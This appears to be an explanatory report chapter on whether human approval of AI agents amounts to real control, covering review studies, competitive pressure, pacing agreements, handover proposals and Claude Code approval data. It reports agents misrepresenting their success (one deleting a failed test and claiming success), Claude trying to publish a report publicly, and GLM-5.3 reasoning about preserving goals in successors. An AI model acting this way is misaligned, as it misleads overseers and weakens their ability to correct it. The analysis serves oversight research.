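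*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, had less encouraging results on harder and more varied tasks. It used questions on specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. Combining people with the model GPT-5-mini raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so a perfect sorting rule could have gained almost nine points. The actual rule gained 0.4 points because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

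The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have added more. But GPT-5-mini is well behind the best current models, and a better model would leave fewer mistakes for anyone to correct. Xu and colleagues also tried splitting hard questions into parts and giving people the parts the AI was unsure of. This helped with long documents but failed completely on the deception tests, which matter most for keeping control of an AI. Apparently, it failed there because the parts covered what the conversation was about but left out whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

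Accuracy is only part of Jain and colleagues' case. They expect people to stay useful partly because humans and AIs have different weaknesses, so an AI that learns to fool one may not fool the other. This advantage shrinks as the reviewers' mistakes overlap. If two reviewers each miss 40 percent of faults, 16 percent get past both when their misses are independent, and 40 percent when they miss the same faults. A second copy of the model that wrote the code may be close to the latter case.

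They also argue that an AI might sabotage its reviews, and that people are the source of information about human values. Even if an AI predicted their answers, as Christiano's approval-directed AI would, people would have to keep checking some of the predictions as their values changed. These reasons support keeping some human review indefinitely, but not human review of everything. They also don't show how a company could sustain that review when its rivals do without it.

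### Tools that want to be agents

People argued about that last problem well before AI could write much code. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* discusses a critique in which Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could stay a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who can ignore it. In his scheme, tools and agents both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then explains the calculation to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Since the first step is the same, he thought programmers could usually choose the safer second step of explaining the calculation.

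The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs would lose to agent AIs, for two reasons. The first is speed. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can't make the system more than twice as fast, a limit that a competitor without the person doesn't have.

The second is that agents become more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem will learn more than one that passively answers questions. Branwen adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always match a tool by only giving advice, and it can act when acting is better. With enough experience to learn when to do each, it should match or beat the tool everywhere.

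The proof assumes that the agent pursues what its owner wants and learns correctly when to hold back. The calculations in which an AI decides for itself whether a veto is worthwhile have the same weakness. Karnofsky wanted a tool because people might fail to build an agent that meets these assumptions.

Branwen's essay has held up well as a forecast, however. Companies did build agents, and customers and the companies' own researchers prefer them for much of their work. Many of these agents still ask for permission before some actions, so they fall between Karnofsky's two categories.

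Branwen's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, suggests how that middle ground might shrink as human help becomes a handicap. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings beforehand. But a chess player who trusts the computer too much loses only a game, and there is no doubt about the computer's goal.

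Amdahl's law also explains why companies' use of human review today is weak evidence about whether they will keep it. If people do 5 percent of the work at one company and a rival has removed them, work that takes the first company a year takes the rival about 11 months when AI doubles the speed of the work it does, but only two months when AI is 100 times as fast. Companies that human review slows only slightly now may therefore find it very hard to keep later.

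Removing reviewers also adds risk, and a rival that had to bear all the resulting harm might keep them. Branwen cites the trading firm Knight Capital, where a fast system failed and people struggled to find the problem before the losses mounted. Knight's own losses gave other trading firms a reason to be careful. If a company lost control of a very capable AI, most of the harm would fall on everyone else, so competition would give the company too little reason to slow down.

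### A leash, and the plan to do without one

The AI researcher John Schulman worries about this even if researchers solve the technical problem of making AIs do what people intend. In a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he predicts that AI will outperform people at basically all jobs, and that companies run by AIs could then operate much faster than those run by people. Militaries and governments would face the same competitive pressure.

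Schulman proposes a "leash" that the AI enforces on itself. Before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone, the AI must get approval from a person who understands the reasons, benefits and drawbacks. It might need to teach her the background and even quiz her. Schulman thinks developers could start now, since a personal assistant that asks before spending money or sharing passwords is also harder to trick.

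The leash directly addresses the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted, but understanding takes time. Suppose an AI-run company makes 100 consequential decisions a week and a person needs an hour to understand each one. Three people could do the job. If the company became ten times as fast and made ten times as many such decisions, it would need 25 people. The arrangement can last only if the number of consequential decisions grows more slowly than the rest of the company's work. An AI that writes both the lesson and the quiz might also teach people to agree with it, so somebody else should write at least some of the questions.

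Schulman expects a lot of pressure to remove the leash because it slows things down. He thinks a more serious flaw is that regulators might extend it to work that AIs should be free to do. He compares this to the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Over-regulation would waste benefits, but the pressure to remove the leash seems more dangerous, because people may not be able to restore control over institutions that AIs already run, whereas they can repeal a bad rule.

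The journalist Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that the leading AI companies already intend AIs to do most of the work of building better AIs, while people read the reports that the AIs write. She says there isn't enough human attention to monitor all the AIs. In the near future she imagines, a research director has barely finished reading one report on a new model when the next arrives, and, according to the AI's own summary, two years of work takes two weeks.

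Those two figures imply a 52-fold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, people could then do at most 1/52 of the original work, or just under 2 percent, even if the AIs took no time at all. In a project that used to take two years, that leaves two weeks for human decisions. Whether this keeps people in control depends on which decisions they make. Spending those two weeks on choosing goals and deciding whether to release a model might give them a lot of control, provided that they could trust what they were reading.

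The companies don't really dispute Piper's account of where the work is going. Anthropic expects that if AI begins to build its own successors, people will shift most of their effort to overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" run by AI. Piper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writing that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. Piper and the companies disagree about whether supervision that relies heavily on other AIs still counts as human oversight. Her title overstates her evidence, since a company can plan to have fewer people watching without planning to lose control. But she is right that a company planning to watch less of the work needs some other reason for confidence, and the experiments on AI-assisted review don't yet provide a strong one.

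### Agreeing to go slower

If competition is what makes human review unaffordable, an agreement among competitors could make it affordable again. Suppose two companies each earn 3 when both keep careful review and 2 when both drop it. If only one drops it, that company earns 4 and the other earns 1. Whatever the other does, each company gains 1 by dropping review, so both do and both are worse off. Now add a penalty P for breaking an agreement, and let q be the chance of detection. Keeping review is the better choice when

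q × P > 1

If inspectors catch nine violations in ten, a penalty of 1.2 is enough. If they catch one in five, the penalty has to be more than 5, which is more than the company could earn by cheating.

Detection is also the main difficulty in practice. Anthropic says a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company which continued in secret while others paused could take the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Arms-control treaties have solved similar problems, but building the systems and the trust took decades.

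Anthropic nevertheless wants the option to exist. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it thinks that pausing alone would mostly change who is in front. This position is reasonable, but it commits the company to little until somebody builds the verification system it depends on. According to IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify such an agreement.

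A pacing agreement could keep most of what people want from AI. If every company kept 5 percent of the work for people and AI did the rest 100 times as fast, research would still go almost 17 times as fast as it did without AI. That would seem slow only in comparison with a competitor going 100 times as fast. A rule about human work would be hard to enforce directly, though, because an inspector can't tell from a logged approval whether anybody read the change. Limits on computing power are probably easier to check, and they would slow the agents to a pace reviewers can match.

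### Handing over on purpose

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. The blogger says AIs could be more virtuous than people, better at difficult judgments, and able to respond to threats that develop too fast for human decisions. The blogger also thinks the AIs should keep examining their own values, because almost everything worth having in the future may depend on moral questions that people have not yet answered.

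The post sets demanding conditions. There should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing their own aims, and they should have stable preferences but be willing to change them for good reasons. They should first prove themselves on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company. There should also be a period when people make the most important decisions mostly in consultation with AI. So the post argues against permanent human control but is compatible with human-led arrangements today.

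Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide for them. But voters can remove a government that disappoints them. If AIs control the legal system, as the post envisages, people may have no way to reverse the handover, and the AIs' willingness to revise their own values is a poor substitute for that power. Somebody must also be able to confirm that the AIs meet the conditions. If people are too slow and limited to supervise an AI's decisions, they may also struggle to judge whether it is wise enough to go unsupervised.

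The post responds to the objection that people would lose their say with a compromise in which humans keep control of nearby resources while AIs decide what happens in distant parts of space. This compromise would protect most of what people now care about, if the AIs kept to it.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes a position between handing over control and keeping it. It accepts that refusing to defer to AIs will become increasingly uncompetitive, and imagines AIs doing virtually all of the work of building their successors, managing risks and choosing strategy. People would keep what it calls "longer-run values-loaded decision making", such as deciding how the Earth should be governed, and the AIs would still accept correction from some group of humans.

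Under Amdahl's law, this division should cause little delay, because choices about long-run values are few and can often wait. People could take months over them without holding up the daily work. Redwood Research also suggests deferring first to AIs that are only just capable enough, because weaker AIs are less likely to be scheming and easier to oversee. Those AIs would then work on making the next generation more trustworthy. Redwood guesses that, with a good start and about a month's lead over competitors, these AIs would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks. It also warns that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that more time would be much better.

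The weak point is that strategy and values are hard to separate. An AI that decides when to build a more powerful successor, or how to respond to a rival country, may also be deciding who governs the Earth later. People could keep the right to make the long-run decisions but find that earlier strategic decisions had left them few options. They would also depend on the AIs continuing to accept correction, since Redwood Research describes full deference as a situation in which people would be in trouble if the AIs were badly misaligned.

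## When human approval is real control

People can keep the right to approve everything an AI does and still have little influence over what happens. Researchers call control that gives people real influence "meaningful human control". The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons, which might kill someone without anybody being properly responsible.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and what it might cause. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues turned these conditions into advice for designers in *Meaningful human control* (2021).

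A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury moves when the temperature changes, but not when only the humidity does. A coding agent that changes course whenever a test fails, but never when an engineer raises a privacy concern, tracks the tests rather than her reasons. For tracing, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises an automated car without understanding the traffic rules.

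Neither condition requires approval. Nobody approves each movement of the mercury, and an AI could respond to people's reasons without asking them every time. A person can also approve every action of a system that doesn't respond to her reasons. Her approval gives her control only if she would refuse when she had a good reason to and her refusal would change what the system does.

The tracing condition is easy to meet formally, because the one person who understands the system may be a designer who never sees the decision. That may be enough for a thermometer, but the designer of a general-purpose agent can't foresee everything people will ask it to do, so somebody closer to the decision has to understand the agent too.

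Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four more practical properties from the two conditions. Each one suggests a question about an approval step:

| Property | Question about an approval step |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it should operate | Has anyone written down what the AI may do, and does it stop at that limit? |
| People and AI have compatible representations of the situation | Does the request describe what will actually happen, in terms the person understands? |
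| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority | Does she have the time, knowledge and power to refuse? |
| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Who approved this, and did that person know she was answerable for it? |

One of their examples is a hiring system that scores video interviews on candidates' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark, and software lists everyone who reaches it. This gives the employer a kind of final say, but no explanation of the scores. The employer wants a more diverse staff, but the AI learned from current employees' interviews and performance reviews, so it may give higher scores to people who resemble them. Moving the pass mark changes how many candidates get through, but it doesn't make the AI respond to the employer's wish for diversity. The arrangement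 fails the second question and probably the third.

### Approving out of habit

Claude Code used to ask its users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue". Five months later, the company reported an approval rate of 97 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, even a perfect reviewer approves 97 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude gave them to approve, which is better evidence of how they review. They probably read the plans but approved individual requests without reading them, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

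Anthropic then ran a direct test, which it used to support Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. A research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked only 13.6 percent of these commands. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, gives enough detail to reconstruct the full comparison:

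| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| AI reviewer approved it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught six of the 116 commands the AI reviewer missed, or about 5 percent. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0 percent to only 89.6 percent. Catching mistakes the AI misses is the usual reason for keeping a human reviewer, and people rarely did so here.

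The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than an engineer with access to her company's database. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and people would presumably catch fewer commands with subtler dangers.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after more than 50 requests. Asking for approval less often should therefore help, but even early on, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

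Many users had already given up this kind of veto. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically. Of those users, 5 percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules that amount to almost the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that counted approvals would miss all of this, because users are never shown a request to approve.

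### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. More encouragingly, experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

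Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight, because they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This seems partly right. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, so many of these people were paying attention. An interruption is better evidence of control than an approval because it takes effort and changes what the agent does next.

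Some of the rise in interruptions comes from how people approve the agent's actions. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so she rarely needs to interrupt it, while someone who approves everything automatically can stop it only by interrupting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more attentive from the start. Interrupting works only when the damage is slow or easy to undo. An engineer has time to stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, but not to stop a deletion that takes a tenth of a second.

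### Too much to read

Approval also stops being real control when nobody can examine the work behind the request. Anthropic studied its own staff in October. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that by August, the staff's agents were working six hours for every hour a person worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half of their working week.

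The 80 percent in Fortin's title is the share of time that interactive sessions spent idle, waiting for a person. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, points out that this counts someone going home for the night as a bottleneck. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how hard people were working, but the reading time is a problem even if nobody is in a hurry.

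People are also less involved in the work that is hardest to judge. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic says this is because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Some of these companies may check the work afterward, but Anthropic wouldn't see those checks.

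A supervisor without time to read the work will read the agent's summary of it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported that it had converted the tests. The risk in a single session is low, but if sessions are independent, someone who approves 40 summaries a week has a 55 percent chance each week of seeing at least one that is seriously false.

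Across the whole company, Anthropic had more than a billion agent decisions to oversee in August 2026. Its human reviewers received about 50 transcripts a week. If each transcript contained 1,000 decisions, the reviewers saw fewer than one decision in 4,500. Employees also watch their own agents, and software blocks some actions, but the small sample limits what the reviewers can discover for themselves. If one transcript in 1,000 contained a certain kind of sabotage, a random sample of 50 would have about a 5 percent chance of including an example. A year of weekly samples would have a 93 percent chance, which is useful for studying a slow problem, but a year is much too long to wait when the problem is urgent.

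### Choosing from the AI's list

An AI can also make most of the choices before it asks for a person's approval. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons Claude Code stopped during its work. The most common, at 35 percent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches that Claude had proposed. Only 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation for an action.

This is often helpful, since the agent may know the code better than she does. But her choice can't show whether the list left out an option she would have preferred. In the hiring example, a recruiter might carefully interview everyone above the pass mark and never learn that the AI had rejected the best candidate. In Anthropic's experiment with data specialists, people mostly followed the agent's preference even when the other defensible option was available.

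A company could test for this by sometimes adding an option the AI had rejected, without marking it. If reviewers often chose that option, the AI's filter would be removing things people want. If they never did, either the filter is good or the reviewers choose whatever looks most like the AI's usual advice. Adding a few deliberately bad options would help show which.

### Losing the skill to disagree

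The reviewer must also be able to recognise a bad proposal. Neely recounts Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that better automation leaves operators less practised when it matters. An engineer who reviews an agent's training code today may have spent years writing her own, but her successor may only ever have reviewed it.

This argument is plausible, but Bainbridge was writing about operators of older machines, and the data on experienced Claude Code users doesn't show whether it applies to them. They may be getting better at noticing when an agent is stuck or has misunderstood a request, while getting worse at the work itself. Noticing those problems is enough for much everyday supervision, but skill at the work matters more when an agent confidently proposes something wrong and the mistake isn't obvious.

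Measuring reviewers' loss of skill would be fairly easy. A company could give its reviewers the same kind of problem each year without AI help and see whether they still find the faults. It would also learn who could take over if it had to switch the agents off.

### When refusing costs too much

Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time may be unable to afford a refusal. Suppose she thinks a proposal has a probability p of causing harm H, and that refusing it costs D in lost work and delay. She should refuse when

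p × H > D

Suppose an AI's proposal could do 100 units of harm. If the company has other ways to get the work done and would lose 1 unit by refusing, the person who approves proposals should refuse whenever she puts the chance of harm above 1 percent. If the company has come to depend on the AI and would lose 40 units, she should refuse only when she puts the chance above 40 percent. Her authority and judgment haven't changed, and she may be right to approve a proposal with a 30 percent chance of harm, but her veto no longer protects anyone from a risk of that size.

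This is one route to what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control. As Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, people delegate important decisions to AI because of competition or because they trust it, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for people to oversee in practice. In active loss of control, by contrast, the AI works around or against oversight.

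*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining any, because AI disrupts something they rely on. This passive loss of control doesn't require a malicious AI, or even a very capable one. The paper lists four things people need to stay in control: the ability to set and change their goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and a system whose parts work toward roughly the same ends.

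An approval step covers only a small part of this. A manager may be able to refuse every proposal an AI makes, but if the company can no longer pursue any other plan, she has lost much of her ability to change the company's goals. Chin and colleagues also stress that control has levels, so losing it at a lower level needn't mean losing it higher up. For example, a company whose managers can't follow the code may still be able to choose its products.

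It is hard to say how far passive loss of control has gone. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", but they excluded the passive kind. Heavy delegation doesn't prove that people have lost control because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, they may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement. OpenAI's two-week pause in July is some evidence that a leading company can still refuse to continue, at least briefly. Other companies could test this before an emergency by going a planned week without agents.

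### An AI that advises on its own successor

An AI that helps choose how to train the next model may have a stake in the result, because the training could determine whether that model shares its goals. Suppose the AI compares two training methods and recommends the first. People can check the benchmark scores in its report, but the AI's reason for recommending that method is much harder to check. The report could be the same whether the AI favoured the method because it works better or because it would preserve the AI's goals in the next model.

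*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by the AI safety lab Apollo Research in October 2026, reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. To Apollo, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. For example, a model that had misunderstood its developers would protect the wrong goals.

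The finding concerns occasional reasoning in one model, and what a model writes before it acts may not determine what it does. GLM-5.3 was also in training, not advising anyone on which model to build. So the finding doesn't show that any AI has slanted such advice. It does make the possibility less speculative, because a model can't deliberately use its influence on future models unless it can think about that influence.

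People who approve a successor should therefore rely on the AI's recommendation as little as they can. They could decide in advance what results would persuade them, then have someone rerun the most important experiments. Advice from another company's model might also help, if that model doesn't share the first one's preferences. None of these steps requires people to work out the AI's preferences, which they may not be able to do.

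### Keeping some decisions for people

The main remedy for empty approval is to ask people to approve far fewer things and to take each request more seriously. A reserved decision is one that, by rule, only a human may make. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), a proposal from the UK think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, applies this idea to AI research. Under the proposal, human researchers sort the AI's expected actions by risk before a project starts, based largely on how hard the actions are to reverse.

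| Kind of action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Routine work | The AI goes ahead at full speed |
| Changes to the training process for the next model | A person, on the basis of a written case |
| Changes to the evaluations that will judge the next model | A person, on the basis of a written case |
| Creating or promoting a successor | Always a person |
| Restarting a run after an emergency stop | A person on a review panel outside the company |

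The evaluations belong on this list because every later approval depends on them. The last row guards against commercial pressure, since managers may be too eager to end a stop that is losing them money.

The hard part is deciding what counts as routine. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell ordinary AI development from true self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. She works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. Its project page, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, describes broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like". The institute wants to identify risk thresholds with developers, so its proposal is still mostly a plan for deciding where the line is.

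Reversibility is a good starting point for choosing which decisions people should approve, but it isn't enough by itself. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8 percent of agents' actions on the public API appeared irreversible, and these included sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to a billion decisions a month, people would have to review eight million, which at ten minutes each would take more than 8,000 full-time reviewers. A company therefore has to reserve human approval for decisions that are both hard to reverse and important. If that left 50 a month and each took four hours, two people could review them with time to spare.

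The same action can also be routine or irreversible depending on the details. In one session at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Both actions are uploads, but nobody can reliably take back a report once strangers have copied it. A rule that reserves certain decisions for people would have to specify the destination as well as the action.

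Claude Code already has simple versions of such rules. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending a company's code or secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do this has to leave the mode or run the command herself. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists actions that no mode approves automatically. Anthropic argues that its AI reviewer is better than people at catching dangerous commands, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

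### Which failures this fixes

Reserved decisions are most useful for preventing people from approving requests out of habit. Someone who sees two serious requests a day is less likely to click through them than someone who sees 200 trivial ones, and a written case is more like the plans that users often reject. But reducing the number of requests may not be enough, because the testers missed five in six dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they were tired. A company should occasionally submit a case with a planted flaw to check whether its reviewers are reading.

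The remedy also helps with the amount of work, because people can spend hours on a few cases. It helps less when the work is opaque. If the AI writes the case, the reviewer is reading another summary and still needs a way to check its claims. The AI would also choose which changes to propose. Requiring each case to describe the alternatives that the AI rejected would give the reviewer more to choose from, but she would still be relying on the AI's descriptions of them.

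Reserving decisions for people does almost nothing to preserve their skill. A person who approves four successor AIs a year gets only four chances to practise a job that changes each time. To stay skilled, she would also need to do some of the ordinary research herself, which would slow the work.

A written rule that reserves some decisions for people does not make refusal practical. A company that would collapse without its next model will find a reason to approve it. But the rule does make it harder to lose control passively, because nobody can hand over a reserved decision without changing the rule. Someone then has to choose each step of gradual delegation, and employees or outsiders can object to that choice.

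Small changes could still add up to a large one. An AI might make 300 routine adjustments to its training data, each easy to undo, that together change the next model's values. People have a second chance to catch this when they decide whether to approve the next model, provided someone examines the adjustments together.

Ginns and colleagues tested their whole structure on paper against five invented incidents, each based on behaviour that AI systems have shown in experiments. It stopped three before they took effect. This is modestly encouraging, but the structure also includes automated monitoring, so the exercise can't show how much the human decisions contributed.

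Human approval of each successor model has been described as a brake on self-improvement. How well it works depends on whether people can keep up with the models. Suppose a harmful goal passes from one model to the next, and reviewers have a 30 percent chance of noticing it each time. Over five generations, they would have an 83 percent chance of catching it. If their chance of noticing it halves with each generation because the models become harder to understand, the overall chance falls to 48 percent, and further reviews add very little. Most of the protection then comes from the first two or three approvals, when reviewers can still understand the models.
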